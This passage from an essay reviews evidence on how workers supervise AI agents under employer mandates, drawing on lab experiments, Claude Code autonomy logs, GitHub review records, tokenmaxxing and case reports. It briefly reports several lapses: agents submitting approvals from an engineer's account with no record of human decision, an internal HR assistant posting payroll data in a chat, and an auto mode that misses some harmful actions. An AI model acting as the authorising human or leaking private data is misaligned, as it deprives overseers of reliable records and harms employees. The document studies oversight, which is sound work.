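The third experiment had 450 participants, recruited online. A random 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for every correct answer, and learned after each question whether they had been right. The others got no bonus or feedback. Participants with the bonus and feedback rejected the assistant's wrong answers 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 20.0 percent for the others. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2 percent compared with 87.6 percent).

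The bonus and feedback therefore made people more selective, which is what a manager would want from review. The extra rejections by Almog's freelancers were about as useful as random ones. Those freelancers wanted to look independent, whereas Shaw and Nave's participants earned money by being right. The difference in results suggests that how employers encourage people to reject AI output matters a great deal.

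Shaw and Nave changed pay and feedback together, so their experiment can't show which one worked. In the checking rule set out earlier, a bonus raises L, the loss from letting an error through. Feedback raises p, because a participant who follows the assistant and learns that she was wrong will expect more errors from it. Feedback may therefore have worked by creating justified distrust. An employer can easily arrange a bonus, but nobody can tell the programmer within seconds whether the change she approved was sound.

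Even with both, participants followed most of the wrong answers. The tiny stakes may explain this. Suppose a participant thinks the assistant is as likely to be wrong as right, and that she would correct a wrong answer 60 percent of the time by working through the question. Checking would then earn her 6 cents on average, excluding the lottery. If her time is worth $12 an hour, checking is financially worthwhile only if it takes less than 18 seconds.

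People without the bonus earned nothing by checking, and they don't seem to have tried their hardest. When answering without the assistant, they got 42.4 percent right, while people with the bonus and feedback got 64.2 percent. Some of what Shaw and Nave call surrender may be a lack of interest in puzzles, and a programmer whose error would overcharge a customer has more reason to check.

Performance-based pay can also increase reliance on AI. Irlenbusch describes an experiment by Greiner and colleagues (2026) in which participants relied more on algorithmic advice when their pay depended on their own performance than when it was fixed. They also relied on it more in a tournament, where pay depends on doing better than others. This is consistent with Shaw and Nave, since someone who wants to be right should use good advice more and bad advice less.

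The tournament is the closest of these experiments to competitive pressure, but it doesn't clearly show that rivalry itself increases reliance, because individual performance pay raised reliance too. Irlenbusch also cites Ackfeld and Güth (2023), who found that people became more willing to share personal information when they had strategic reasons to do so and could compare themselves with their peers. Irlenbusch suggests that this may reflect competition rather than confidence in whoever collects the data. Similarly, a worker might accept an agent's output to keep up with her colleagues rather than because she trusts it.

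Other experiments in the review suggest that people may respond less precisely to an AI's error rate than the checking rule assumes. Diecidue and colleagues (2026) found that decision-makers can fail to distinguish adequately between different probabilities that a machine's prediction is right. Chevrier and colleagues (2024) found that participants followed poor advice more readily when it came from an algorithm than from a person, and earned less as a result. A user who knows that her agent has become less reliable may still adjust her checking too little.

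### Taking and avoiding the blame

Employers often try to make people careful by holding them responsible for the result. In the experiments Irlenbusch reviews, being held responsible makes some people less willing to use AI and others more willing.

Allen and Choudhury (2022) found that experienced workers were more averse to algorithms because they felt more accountable for the consequences of accepting bad advice. Irlenbusch thinks this response may be rational, since these workers are responsible for a system they don't fully control. But being averse to an algorithm is different from checking it carefully. A senior programmer accountable for the billing software may write the change herself, and if her employer forbids that, we can't tell from Allen and Choudhury's finding what she will do instead.

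In two experiments by Hüholt and Szech (2026), participants' moral choices affected real donations. Participants delegated these choices to AI more often than to another person, apparently because it let them shed responsibility. An experiment by Feier and colleagues (2022) suggests that delegating to a machine can reduce blame. When a delegated task ended in a bad monetary outcome, others treated the delegator more leniently if a machine had failed, but not noticeably more leniently if a human agent had.

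Under the checking rule, leniency gives a person less reason to check, because she is penalized less for an error she lets through. An employer who blames the agent for every bad invoice could discourage checking without meaning to.

People may sometimes prefer not to know what an AI did. Köbis and colleagues (2025) studied people who could ask an AI to act dishonestly for their benefit. People asked for dishonesty more often when they instructed the AI indirectly, by setting it a goal or training it, which left their intentions ambiguous. People usually instruct agents by giving them goals. A sales manager who tells an agent to win back lapsed customers might suspect that its emails exaggerate, but if she read them, she could no longer claim not to know. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment studied what people asked for, not whether they checked the result.

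People can also be reluctant to use AI for reasons that have little to do with AI. Irlenbusch reports that Ivanova-Stenzel (2025) found participants underused both human and AI agents, even when the agents were demonstrably better than they were. They seemed to value deciding for themselves. In a related experiment, information about the AI's performance increased reliance but rarely removed the desire for control. Someone who wants to keep control would resent being required to use AI as much as someone who expects it to make errors, but would have no special reason to look for errors.

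### Colleagues' habits and regret

Social pressure is hard to create among strangers in a laboratory, so researchers often use vignettes, short stories that participants imagine themselves in. In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) asked people living in the United Kingdom to imagine being new at a consulting firm and having to write a market analysis. The new employee can get help from a senior analyst or from an AI tool such as ChatGPT, and looks at what others do.

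The researchers randomly varied three things: whether the usual practice was to ask the analyst or the AI, whether the employee had observed colleagues or a superior, and whether the employee followed the practice. Every version ended with the client complaining that the report lacked critical insights. Participants then rated how much they regretted the decision.

Regret was higher when the employee had gone against the usual practice. It was also higher on average when the employee had chosen the AI, though the difference was smaller if using AI was normal at the firm. This gives one reason people might use a tool they distrust. If the analysis fails, someone who used AI like everyone else has less to blame herself for than if she had been the only one using it.

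Where AI use is normal, then, people expect to regret a bad result less. Expected regret is part of the reason users check, so widespread use could make them less careful without making them more trusting. Kornowicz and colleagues didn't test this, because the employee in their story never had to decide how closely to read the AI's contribution. Participants also didn't choose between the AI and the analyst, because that choice was fixed in the story.

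Participants also blamed technology less than they blamed people, and this increased their regret over choosing AI. This contrasts with the leniency that Feier and colleagues found. Others may go easier on a person whose machine failed, while she feels worse because she has nobody to share the blame with. Under a mandate, she can share it with the manager who gave the order. That might reduce both her regret and her care, as the account of shifted responsibility predicts, but nobody had given an order in this story.

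Whether the employee had observed colleagues or a superior made no significant difference to regret. A mandate could still have a stronger effect than a colleague's example, because the superior in the story simply had a habit of using AI or asking the analyst, and did not threaten anyone with a poor review.

Kornowicz and colleagues also cite Alexander and colleagues (2018), who found that seeing others use an algorithm increased adoption more than learning how accurate it was. If that holds for agents, sharing a team's usage figures could speed up an agent's adoption more than sharing the results of any test of its code.

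### When help arrives without a request

Workplace software increasingly offers AI help that users haven't requested. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked 761 full-time workers in the United States to imagine preparing a client presentation. In some versions, the worker asked ChatGPT or a colleague for help, and in others the help came unasked. For example, a message from ChatGPT popped up, offering to work on ideas if the worker uploaded the data.

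Participants found unrequested help more threatening to their sense of being competent and independent than help they had asked for. Those who felt more threatened were less willing to accept the help or use it again, and they expected it to improve their performance less. Asking an AI for help was also more threatening than asking a colleague.

A follow-up with 571 people compared AI that offered help with AI that provided it without asking. Both were more threatening than help the worker had requested, and there was no significant difference between them. An employer who lets workers decline an agent's help may therefore not make the agent less threatening, although a larger study might find a small benefit.

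The lower expectation of the tool is the most relevant result because it is close to what trust means here. It suggests that pressure can create distrust. A mandate might lead some workers to think less of an agent before they have seen any of its work. If so, a survey that finds more distrust among workers under a mandate doesn't show that employers are forcing bad tools on them. It would also be harder to predict how distrust affects checking, because people who distrust an agent that makes them feel incompetent may look for errors to restore their pride, or avoid reading its work because they find it unpleasant.

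Harari and Amir asked people how they would react to a story about a pop-up, but the reaction to a real one could wear off in a week. The worker in the story could also close the window, while a worker with a quota has no equivalent option.

### Putting distrust and compulsion together

None of these experiments independently varies whether participants have a reason to distrust the AI and whether they must use it, and Irlenbusch's review describes none that does. Shaw and Nave came closest by measuring trust and randomly assigning a time limit, but their participants could always ignore the assistant.

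Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose each participant sees one wrong answer, and making people distrustful lowers the share who follow it from 80 to 60 percent when using the AI is optional. About 160 people would give a good chance of detecting that drop. Now suppose requiring people to use the AI halves the drop, so that 70 percent of distrustful people follow the wrong answer. Detecting the halving would take roughly 2,500 people, more than took part in all three of Shaw and Nave's experiments combined. Giving each person several questions would reduce the number needed, but it would also let people learn about the AI during the experiment.

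Researchers could easily make participants use the assistant by showing its answer automatically beside every question and requiring them to submit or edit that answer rather than start with an empty box. They could create distrust by first showing participants a few of the assistant's real mistakes. Having participants rate their trust before the main task would also remove the doubt about cause and effect in Shaw and Nave's estimate.

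The results might still be a poor guide to how people behave in offices. Volunteers for a study of AI may distrust it less than the average employee does, and seven puzzles take too little time for anyone to become complacent or tired. Both could make participants look more careful than workers, while the small stakes probably make them look less careful. These biases may not cancel out, so a figure such as 80 percent isn't a reliable estimate for programmers reading code. The directions of the effects are more likely to apply at work, particularly that people catch more errors when they gain by being right and that haste makes it harder to correct the errors they notice.

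Fear of losing one's job is the hardest part to reproduce in a laboratory. Researchers can't threaten volunteers with dismissal, and participants who dislike the rules can quit. But researchers can offer participants future work, as Almog did with freelancers. They could promise it to those who use the AI most, and plant errors in the AI's answers to see whether people competing for the work still read those answers.

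## Records of how people supervise agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission before each action unless the user changes its settings. Users can read every command before the agent runs it or turn on automatic approval. Either way, Anthropic has a record of what they did that doesn't depend on how careful they think they are.

### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

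These figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five sessions a day. Such heavy users may have been comfortable with the agent from the start, so the curve mixes changes in each person's behavior over time with differences between heavy and light users.

One reading is that users grow lax, as research on automation complacency would lead us to expect after a run of good results. Someone who approves everything automatically no longer sees a command before it runs. Anthropic prefers another reading, in which new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic has a stake in this reading because it sells the agent and uses the finding to argue against rules requiring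 people to approve every action.

The shift to automatic approval, from 20 to 40 percent of sessions, probably can't explain the whole rise in interruptions from 5 to 9 percent of turns. If it did, and sessions were about equally long, users would have to interrupt in 1 percent of turns when approving each step and 21 percent when approving automatically. Harder tasks may account for some of the rise, as Anthropic acknowledges.

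Many interruptions aren't corrections. Anthropic used its own model to classify 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 percent, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users inform or correct the agent in about one turn in 35, if those shares hold for them. That would be close supervision if the agent went wrong once in 40 turns, but poor supervision if it went wrong once in five.

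To tell the two readings apart, researchers need to know when the agent made mistakes. Experts could review a random sample of sessions, mark the first serious error in each, and see whether the user stopped the agent, fixed the error later or never noticed. As automatic approval rises, the share of errors users catch should hold steady if they have only changed their method, but fall if they have grown lax. The researchers would also have to follow the same people over time on tasks of similar difficulty. A later report from Anthropic covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two sessions each.

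Intervening less can be sensible when an agent is improving. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. More worryingly, on the service through which other companies build agents on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87 percent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones, where mistakes are presumably more likely. Both percentages are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

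The meaning of automatic approval has also changed since February. Claude Code now has an "auto mode" meant to block dangerous actions without asking the user, so a user who turns it on has handed some of the checking to software rather than given up on it. In August 2026, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that this was better than constant requests for permission, which people tire of and click through, but noted that it would still have missed 11 percent of the harmful actions in one test.

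### How projects handle agents' code

Developers of public software usually propose a change as a pull request, which others can comment on before someone merges it into the project. GitHub, a site that hosts these projects, records the whole exchange. Many researchers use AIDev, a collection of 932,791 pull requests by coding agents. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes the part they use most, 33,596 pull requests from projects that at least 100 people have bookmarked.

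Projects merge agents' changes quickly. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compared 18,375 merged changes made with an agent's help and 95,759 written by people, all in Java projects. The agents' changes waited a median of 0.6 hours to be merged and people's waited 9.7 hours, although the agents' were larger (93 changed lines against 52). But the typical project in that sample had only three contributors. Someone who works nearly alone has no colleague to wait for, and may have read the code in her own editor before proposing it.

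Agents' changes also draw little visible human attention. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61 percent of the 33,596 pull requests and only AI reviewers for another 23 percent. People visibly took part in the remaining 16 percent. But in the projects that allowed a comparison between agents' and people's pull requests, people took part in 30 percent of agents' and 31 percent of people's. The low overall figure seems to be due in large part to projects that record little review of any pull request.

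In those same projects, about a quarter of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a failing test, compared with under 2 percent of human comments on people's changes. Measuring review by counting comments would include these instructions.

The results depend on the dataset as well as the measure. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) counted silent merges, in which nobody but the author commented on or reviewed the pull request. They made up 79 percent of agents' pull requests in AIDev and 49 percent in another collection, MOSAIC-3M. OpenAI's Codex wrote 65 percent of the 33,596 pull requests in AIDev, and *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026) puts its share at half in an expanded version with 71,677. An average across AIDev therefore largely describes how people use Codex.

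*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covers the longest period, with over 2.5 million pull requests from 2,860 projects up to February 2026.

| Merged changes | Agents', mid-2025 | Agents', early 2026 | People's, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | Over 50% | About 12% | About 14% |
| Median time to merge | About 20 minutes | 2 to 3 hours | About 8 hours |

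The first row shows the opposite of what we would expect if people inevitably grew lax with agents. Projects that skipped some reviews also seemed to choose which ones to skip, leaving 69 percent of agents' changes to tests unreviewed but only 25 percent of agents' bug fixes.

Much of this review came from the person who had set the agent to work. She was the only human reviewer of 40 percent of agents' changes, whereas authors were the only human reviewers of 21.5 percent of people's changes. Agarwal and colleagues point out that whether her review is independent depends on whether the agent counts as the author or as her tool. If the agent is the author, she is an independent reviewer, and independent review is more common for agents' code than for people's. If the agent is her tool, she is reviewing her own work. In both cases, her review counts as a user checking an agent.

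Individual reviewers seem to have become more lenient toward agents. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents in the first seven months of 2025. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the share ending in approval rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in people's earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

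The researchers think habit explains this better than deserved trust, because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. That inference is weak, because better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on, and a reviewer who keeps finding nothing has good reason to look less hard. The researchers had no measure of whether the agents' code had improved. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same data, found that the comments people still made were as long and specific as before.

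This result and that of Agarwal and colleagues can both be true, although they describe theirs as the opposite. Projects may have begun to review more of their agents' changes while each reviewer approved a larger share of the changes she saw. The data also cover different periods, since the 400 reviewers' records end in July 2025, when the rise in review coverage had barely begun.

### Review load and rollbacks

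Reviewers have far more code to read than they used to. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public projects from 224 organisations that develop AI, with 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183 percent. Over the same period, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36 percent of their earlier level on changes with detectable AI use, and to 46 percent on other changes.

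The paper treats this as a sign of reduced attention. But a contributor who submits 2.8 times as much code and gets 46 percent as many comments per line receives about 1.3 times as many comments in total. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover somewhat different groups. Still, reviewers seem more likely to be overloaded than to have stopped trying. The decline also appears in changes without detectable AI use, which suggests that trust in agents isn't the main cause, although some of those changes may contain unlabelled AI code. The Meta figures given earlier, which show more code per developer and slower reviews, are also consistent with overloaded reviewers.

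Measurements from inside companies are scarcer and often come from vendors. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes a report on more than 500 developers by Multitudes, which sells tools for tracking engineering work. Developers merged 27.2 percent more pull requests, and their commits outside usual hours rose 19.6 percent. The company's founder said interviewees described extra pressure to get more done. The report can't establish that AI caused either change or show whether the out-of-hours work was writing code, checking it or repairing it.

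The same article covers DORA's finding that teams using more AI more often had to roll back or patch code after release. That finding comes from a survey in which people described their own teams. *Not All Agents Are Equal* uses records of public projects instead, and reports that projects reverted 6.1 percent of Codex's changes, about half the rate for people's. Codex may get easier work, however, and a team that releases more changes can have more rollbacks even if its failure rate stays the same. At a 5 percent failure rate, 1,000 changes would lead to 50 rollbacks and 1,272 changes to about 64.

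Rollbacks are also hard to interpret as a measure of checking, because a team can undo a fault only after someone notices it. A team that reads none of its agents' work and has few customers to report faults may go months without a rollback.

### What a four-minute approval can mean

Suppose the programmer's agent opens a pull request for the billing software at 10:00. The automated tests pass at 10:03, and the change is approved from her account at 10:04.

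GitHub's record of the approval doesn't show how carefully she checked the code. She may have spent the previous hour reading the nine files in her own editor and running the new code on last month's invoices, with the tests as a last precaution, or she may have just seen that the tests passed and clicked the button.

The size of the change narrows the possibilities a little. If it has 900 lines and she first saw them at 10:00, she would have had to read almost four lines a second, so she can't have read them closely. Four minutes is plenty for a ten-line change. We can infer even less from a long wait. Among the 400 reviewers described above, the median time from opening to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 as they gained experience, and they can have spent hardly any of that time reading.

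When a record shows that a person approved a change, that person may not have approved it. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines the records of Bashi AI, a London start-up with three engineers where Manji is the technical lead. Over less than three weeks in the autumn of 2026, Manji's account approved 86 pull requests, and an agent submitted every approval. Most went through a script that approved a change only if every automatic check had passed. Manji had made the decision for some of the approvals and left others to the agents, but nobody recorded which.

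Records can also understate human review. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) examined 54 merges in which an automated account gave the final approval, and in 33 of them a person had already completed a review.

Faults found later can show whether a programmer reads the changes she approves, which a single approval can't show. In the earlier example, 4.3 percent of the changes that passed the tests were still wrong. Among 1,000 four-minute approvals, about 43 would be faulty if the programmer read none of them, and about nine if she read them all and caught 80 percent of the errors. A company could tell the two cases apart after a few hundred changes, provided the faults come to light.

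Thorough tests would make a quick approval more reasonable, but someone has to check the tests. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026) looked at large public projects before and after they began running automatic checks on each change. In three of them, Pandas, Spark and TensorFlow, the share of pull requests that altered tests and got no review then rose.

### Joining a trust survey to the logs

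None of these records includes what users think of the agent or why they use it. A programmer who turns on automatic approval because the agent has always worked for her leaves the same log as one who expects it to fail but has a quota to meet by Friday, so logs alone can't identify reluctant users. Public projects are also a poor place to look for them, since many contributors are volunteers whom nobody has ordered to use an agent.

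A company about to introduce a usage mandate could fill this gap at modest cost by letting outside researchers survey its programmers before the announcement. The researchers would ask how many of the agent's next ten changes the programmers expect to contain a serious error, and how much they would use the agent if nobody cared whether they did. The researchers would link the answers to the logs through a code the employer never sees, because people will not admit distrust to a manager who is about to require the tool. Manji did something similar on a tiny scale by comparing two engineers' survey answers with their company's logs.

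Half the teams, chosen at random, would then come under the mandate three months before the others. Besides approvals, the logs would have to record which files people opened, what they ran, what they changed before accepting the agent's work, and whether a person or an agent submitted the approval. The table gives invented results for one such measure, the share of the agent's changes in which the programmer opened every file.

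| Group | Before | Three months later | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrustful, under the mandate | 60% | 45% | −15 |
| Distrustful, not yet under it | 60% | 57% | −3 |
| Trusting, under the mandate | 40% | 35% | −5 |
| Trusting, not yet under it | 40% | 38% | −2 |

After subtracting the change in the waiting teams, the effect of the mandate is −12 points for distrustful programmers and −3 for trusting ones. In this example, distrustful programmers still check more than trusting ones under pressure, but their lead shrinks from 20 points to 10.

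Under the mandate, distrustful programmers would also start handing agents tasks they used to do themselves. The researchers would therefore need the remedy described earlier, in which everyone reviews the same set of changes with known errors, some before the mandate and some after. This would also catch people who open files without reading them because they know the system counts opened files.

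The study would need a fairly large company. If a quarter of 1,000 programmers distrust the agent, each half of the experiment has about 125 of them. If the share of changes that programmers open in full has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across programmers, the smallest effect the study could reliably detect among the distrustful is about 11 points, or somewhat larger if teammates behave alike. Detecting a smaller effect would take several companies. Even then, the study would measure only the effect of pressure from the employer, because a company can delay its own mandate for half its teams but has no control over its competitors.

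## Case reports from companies, hospitals and AI laboratories

In early October 2026 an employee of an online retailer in Hangzhou spent half an hour on a notice about a price change, a job that normally takes ten minutes. Staff had to show in weekly reports what they had done with AI, so the employee asked an AI tool for a draft. The draft was full of invented figures. The employee discarded it, adapted a notice from the previous year and reported the work as written with AI assistance.

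The story is one of five first-person accounts in Huxiu's *打工人，开始“表演”AI提效* (2026), whose title means roughly that workers have begun to "perform" AI efficiency. The employee used AI only for the sake of the report, caught the errors and kept none of the output, but the manager's records show another success for AI. Case reports can capture details like these, which a usage log would not show, but they are a poor guide to how often such things happen.

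### From memos to leaderboards

Company policies requiring staff to use AI drew wide attention in the spring of 2025. Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, told staff in a memo that using AI was now "a baseline expectation" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*). Teams had to show why AI could not do the work before they could hire, and Lütke added AI use to performance reviews. The language-learning company Duolingo announced a similar policy weeks later. That summer the head of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, said he had given engineers a week to start using AI coding assistants and had fired some who did not and had no good reason.

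An engineer could satisfy an order like Coinbase's by opening the tool once, but by 2026 many employers wanted to measure how much their staff used AI. *Use AI on the Job—Or Else*, from the staffing consultancy Korn Ferry, describes a manager who found a new category called "technology utilization" on her performance review. According to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, Amazon aimed to have more than 80 percent of its developers use AI every week and began tracking how many tokens they used. A token is about three quarters of a word that a model reads or writes, and AI companies measure and bill use in tokens.

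Employees responded by running up their token counts, which became known as tokenmaxxing. Some at Amazon had agents do pointless tasks to climb an internal leaderboard. Employees can feel bound by a quota even when the company has not set one. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon had told staff that token counts would not affect their reviews, but that several employees said they suspected managers looked at them anyway.

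Meta had a leaderboard too, built by an employee, which ranked about 85,000 workers by the number of tokens they used. Roytburg reports that they used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 23.5 million per worker per day. That is over 17 million words, nearly 150 times what a person could read in eight hours at 250 words a minute. Most of this text didn't need to be read, because the count includes input to the model, and an agent may load the same files hundreds of times during one task. Still, nobody can check an agent's work at that volume by reading all of it, and ranking workers by tokens rewards them for increasing the volume.

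None of these reports shows that the tokenmaxxers distrusted AI. At the medical device company with the 200-query quota, even employees who had chosen to try the assistant padded their counts. The reports document pressure and gaming, but not what the same people did with the agents' output on work that mattered.

More than 1,000 Amazon employees signed the *AI Open Letter* from AECJ, a group of Amazon staff who campaign on climate. The letter calls for a more responsible rollout of AI, but the signers' objections are not necessarily about the accuracy of the company's coding agent.

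### The employers' case

Some of employers' reasons for pushing workers to use AI are good. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, called Amazon's reported tokenmaxxing unhealthy, but also told Roytburg that most people will not try a new way of working without an incentive. The experiment with Chinese sales workers supports his point about incentives, since the workers avoided a good algorithm for months until the company made them use it. Korn Ferry adds that the employees least likely to use AI are often those who have spent a career learning a skill, such as software developers. These employees may be the best judges of AI's output, but they also have the most to lose if it turns out to be good.

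Heavy AI use can also make financial sense. TechRadar's *Amazon workers are apparently 'tokenmaxxing' AI platforms to hit arbitrary usage targets* cites a study by Jellyfish, a company that analyses engineering work, in which the heaviest AI users consumed about ten times as many tokens as average but were only twice as productive. TechRadar presents this as a poor return. But if an average developer uses $200 worth of tokens a month and a heavy user $2,000, the extra $1,800 buys as much additional work as an average developer produces, for far less than a developer's salary. This comparison depends on how Jellyfish measured productivity. If it counted finished changes, some of the extra output may be code that nobody read.

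Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that something was wrong if an engineer on $500,000 a year was not using $250,000 worth of tokens. At that price, AI has to raise the engineer's output by half to pay for itself. Nvidia sells the chips that process the tokens, and Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have invested heavily in the technology they urge their staff to use. Bryan Ackermann of Korn Ferry says employers are grading people on AI use as part of "a massive push to prove that AI investments made sense". An employer with that motive needs high usage figures whether or not its staff use AI well.

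### Rising bills and Amazon's memo

By the summer of 2026 many companies were having second thoughts about AI, mainly because of the cost. In ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026), an Associated Press story, Jue Wang of the consultancy Bain said that token costs at the large businesses it advised had been doubling almost every other month. Wang gave the example of $200 a month for each of 20,000 developers, or $4 million a month. Doubling every two months would bring that to $256 million a month after a year. Osmonbekov mentions an unnamed company that spent $500 million on Anthropic's Claude in one month because it had set no limits.

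Amazon closed its leaderboard in May. On October 27 it published a memo to its software engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026). Terkowitz, a senior engineer, called measures such as token use "deeply flawed" and warned that they could raise costs and complexity if managers turned them into targets. If AI did not benefit an engineer's work, Terkowitz considered that "a finding, not a failing" and said the engineer should document why and tell their manager.

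That sentence gives an engineer who distrusts AI an acceptable reason to refuse it, which few other mandates do. The rest of the memo partly undercuts that reason. Terkowitz also wrote that usage measures correlate well with the results Amazon cares about, and that engineers who don't take the time to learn AI risk being left behind. Managers are to look at the people around the 10th percentile of AI use on their teams and find out why they use it so little. An engineer may raise her usage a little to avoid that conversation.

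The evidence for the correlation is thin. EconoTimes' *Amazon Reorients AI Metrics Around Customer and Business Outcomes* (2026) points out that Amazon gave no figures for the gains on the teams that used AI most. Even a strong correlation could arise because productive teams had more work to give to agents.

Terkowitz's list of flawed measures also includes counts of code reviews, which matter more for checking than token counts do. An engineer who approves ten changes unread scores ten times as high as one who spends the afternoon finding a serious fault in a single change. A company that dropped all its token targets but kept counting reviews could still reward engineers for approving changes without checking them.

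The bills drove most of the retreat, so we can infer little from it about whether unchecked work had caused harm. Lütke's complaint of September 2026 is an exception. After making AI a baseline expectation, he objected to "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that save the sender time and leave the checking to the colleagues who receive them.

### Five workers in China

Huxiu's accounts show the same shift from counting AI use to demanding results, which reached large Chinese technology companies around June. People continued to game the requirements, but they now needed better stories to do so.

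| Worker | What the employer looked at | Response | What happened to checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations, online retailer, Hangzhou | A weekly usage ranking, then weekly examples of time saved | Ran a "competitor monitoring" task while watching videos | Ignored the pointless output, but checked real work section by section |
| Product manager, internet company, Beijing | Willingness to write code with AI, then AI's contribution to each stage of planning | Delivered AI output almost unchanged | Colleagues found the logical errors |
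| Event planner, Shenzhen | A 70 percent usage rate, with 20 percent off the performance assessment for missing it | Joined in a contest to build AI workflows, many of which nobody used | Staff discovered the gaps in a colleague's AI-written plan while carrying it out |
| Salesperson, software company, Shanxi | The share of work that involved AI | Had AI make up accounts of how AI had helped that week | Read the AI's weekly report before sending it |
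| Software engineer, Guangzhou | Progress in moving the department to AI | Built AI tools, mostly with pleasure | Not described |

In Beijing and Shenzhen, someone other than the person who had used the AI found the errors. The product manager's team had to hold new meetings to fix requirements that made no sense. Under the checking rule, the product manager had little to lose from an error (a low L) because colleagues had to deal with it, while the new manager saw the usage figures and a busy team with modern methods.

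Pressure also created new checking work. The Shenzhen planner's boss began to run staff's plans through an AI reviewer after reading them. The reviewer produced long lists of comments, some useful and some impossible to carry out, and staff had to explain why they had or had not followed each one. They may well have been checking AI output more carefully than any survey respondent, though they would have been glad to give up the task.

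The salesperson's account includes the most serious failure. A colleague in human resources followed an online tutorial to build an internal AI assistant in a day, and loaded it with attendance records, performance reviews and the payroll. When someone in the company chat asked about pay, the assistant posted the details. The boss praised the colleague's speed and later had access limits added. Nothing suggests that the colleague distrusted the assistant. This looks more like a case of enthusiasm encouraged by the boss, with nobody assigned to check who could see the data.

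Three of the five workers said that AI saved them a meaningful amount of time. The salesperson would keep using it for slides and documents even without the appraisal, but never gives it work that requires professional judgement. On those tasks the salesperson distrusts AI and avoids it, rather than relying on it reluctantly. The salesperson resented having to make a show of using AI. An employer who concluded from these accounts that staff dislike AI would be wrong about most of the five.

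### Changes too large to read

Agents can produce more real work than anyone can review, which is the opposite problem from a padded token count. In 404 Media's *Software Developers Say AI Is Rotting Their Brains*, a designer at a medium-sized technology company said staff had orders to use agents for broad changes across the company's code. The designer said there was "no way to evaluate" whether so much code was well written or secure, especially with hundreds of colleagues doing the same.

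Of the company cases, this one is closest to reluctant reliance on an agent, because the designer distrusts the code but is under orders to produce it. The part about colleagues also adds to the example of the nine files, because two changes can each be correct on their own and still fail together. A reviewer facing hundreds of simultaneous changes would have to check the combinations as well. Each check then takes longer and finds less, so it is less worthwhile under the checking rule.

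The account omits what the designer did next. Staff might have approved the changes without reading them, checked only a sample, written more tests or quietly made smaller changes than ordered. The company might also have had safeguards that a designer would not see.

Unread code should cause outages, but the best-known example is disputed. Early in 2026, the Financial Times linked several outages at Amazon to AI-written code. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools, and that its cause was a user's error, unrelated to AI, which the company's systems had allowed to spread. Amazon has the records, but it also sells the tools and so has a reason to defend them. "User error" can be ambiguous, because an engineer who approves an agent's mistake has also made an error. Amazon's reply denies that this happened here, but outsiders cannot check the denial without the internal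 review.

Even friendly accounts document speed better than review. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) describes how Amazon's Velocity Labs team took an open-source AI model from concept to public release in less than a week. A team could do that with excellent automatic tests and a few very good reviewers, or by skipping most of the review.

### Nurses and sepsis alerts

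Hospital alarms are much simpler than AI agents, but hospitals often require nurses to act on them, so the pressure to rely on them is unusually easy to see. The Associated Press story *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* (Perrone, 2025) describes the case of Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Henderson, Nevada. The hospital's computer system flagged a new patient for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital's protocol called for Hart to give a large dose of intravenous fluid immediately.

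Hart examined the patient and found signs of dialysis. Failing kidneys cannot remove much fluid, so a large dose of fluid could do serious harm. Hart raised the problem with the supervising nurse, who said to follow the protocol. A nearby doctor then stepped in, and the patient got a slow infusion instead.

Here the check found an error but almost made no difference. The checking rule includes only the chance that a check finds an error (d), but a worker who cannot reject the output also needs someone to act on what she finds. Suppose the programmer finds 80 percent of errors and her manager lets her fix only half of those. Her check, which costs $10, is then worth $8 instead of the $16 in the original example. A careful person could learn to stop checking after a few experiences like Hart's, and resignation might begin this way.

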